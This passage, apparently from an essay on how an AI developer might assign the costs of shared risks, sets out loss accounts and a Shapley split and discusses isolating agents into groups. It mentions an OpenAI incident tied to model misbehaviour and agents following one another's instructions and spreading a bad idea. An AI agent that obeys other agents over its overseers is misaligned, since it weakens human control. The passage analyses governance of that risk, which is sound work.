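| Chat | 0.08 | 0.04 | 20 | 0 |
| API agents | 0.16 | 0.06 | 50 | 0 |
| Internal agents | 0.11 | 0.05 | 55 | 25 |
| Shared flaw | – | 0.20 | – | 100 |
| **Total** | **0.35** | **0.35** | **125** | **125** |

Both methods add up to the total, but only the separate account lists the flaw on its own line, where it makes up 57% of expected loss and 80% of expected shortfall. That account also gives one owner the whole benefit of preventing the flaw, instead of splitting that benefit among three managers.

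The main disadvantage, as when research bears the whole charge, is that product managers have little reason to limit the damage done through their own products. The owner of the account would therefore need a budget that could pay for safeguards in other teams' products.

A new product creates a similar problem. If the developer launched a fourth product that would lose 50 billion through the flaw, the account's expected loss would rise by 0.05 billion a year, although the account's owner might have had no say in the launch. The developer could charge the new product for the increase, or require the owner's approval. It could also keep publishing how much of the account's harm would occur through each product, without charging the products for it, so that product managers could still see how exposed they were.

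The separate account seems better for deciding who should prevent a shared flaw, if its owner has money and authority. Letting the owner estimate the size of the account would be a bad idea, because JPMorgan's investment office showed what can happen when a unit builds the model that measures its own risk.

One account may not be enough for the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI concluded was as much a failure of alignment, meaning how the models behaved, as of security. Its technical report groups the remedies into research infrastructure security, monitoring of the models' reasoning, alignment, and incident response, and different teams would probably be responsible for these. If either better alignment or better security would have prevented the whole attack, a Shapley split would charge the alignment and security teams half the loss each, but it would also halve each team's reward for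 preventing the attack.

It is not obvious who is responsible for agents' influence on one another, because the people who train a model affect how readily its agents cooperate and the people who run the infrastructure determine whether the agents can communicate. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may have made them more willing to follow one another's instructions.

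A developer could put one executive in charge of this risk and limit how many agents can reach one another. If it divided 1,200 agents into 24 isolated groups of 50, a bad idea could spread to at most 50 agents. But if all the groups ran on the same model, several of them might still independently come up with the same bad idea.
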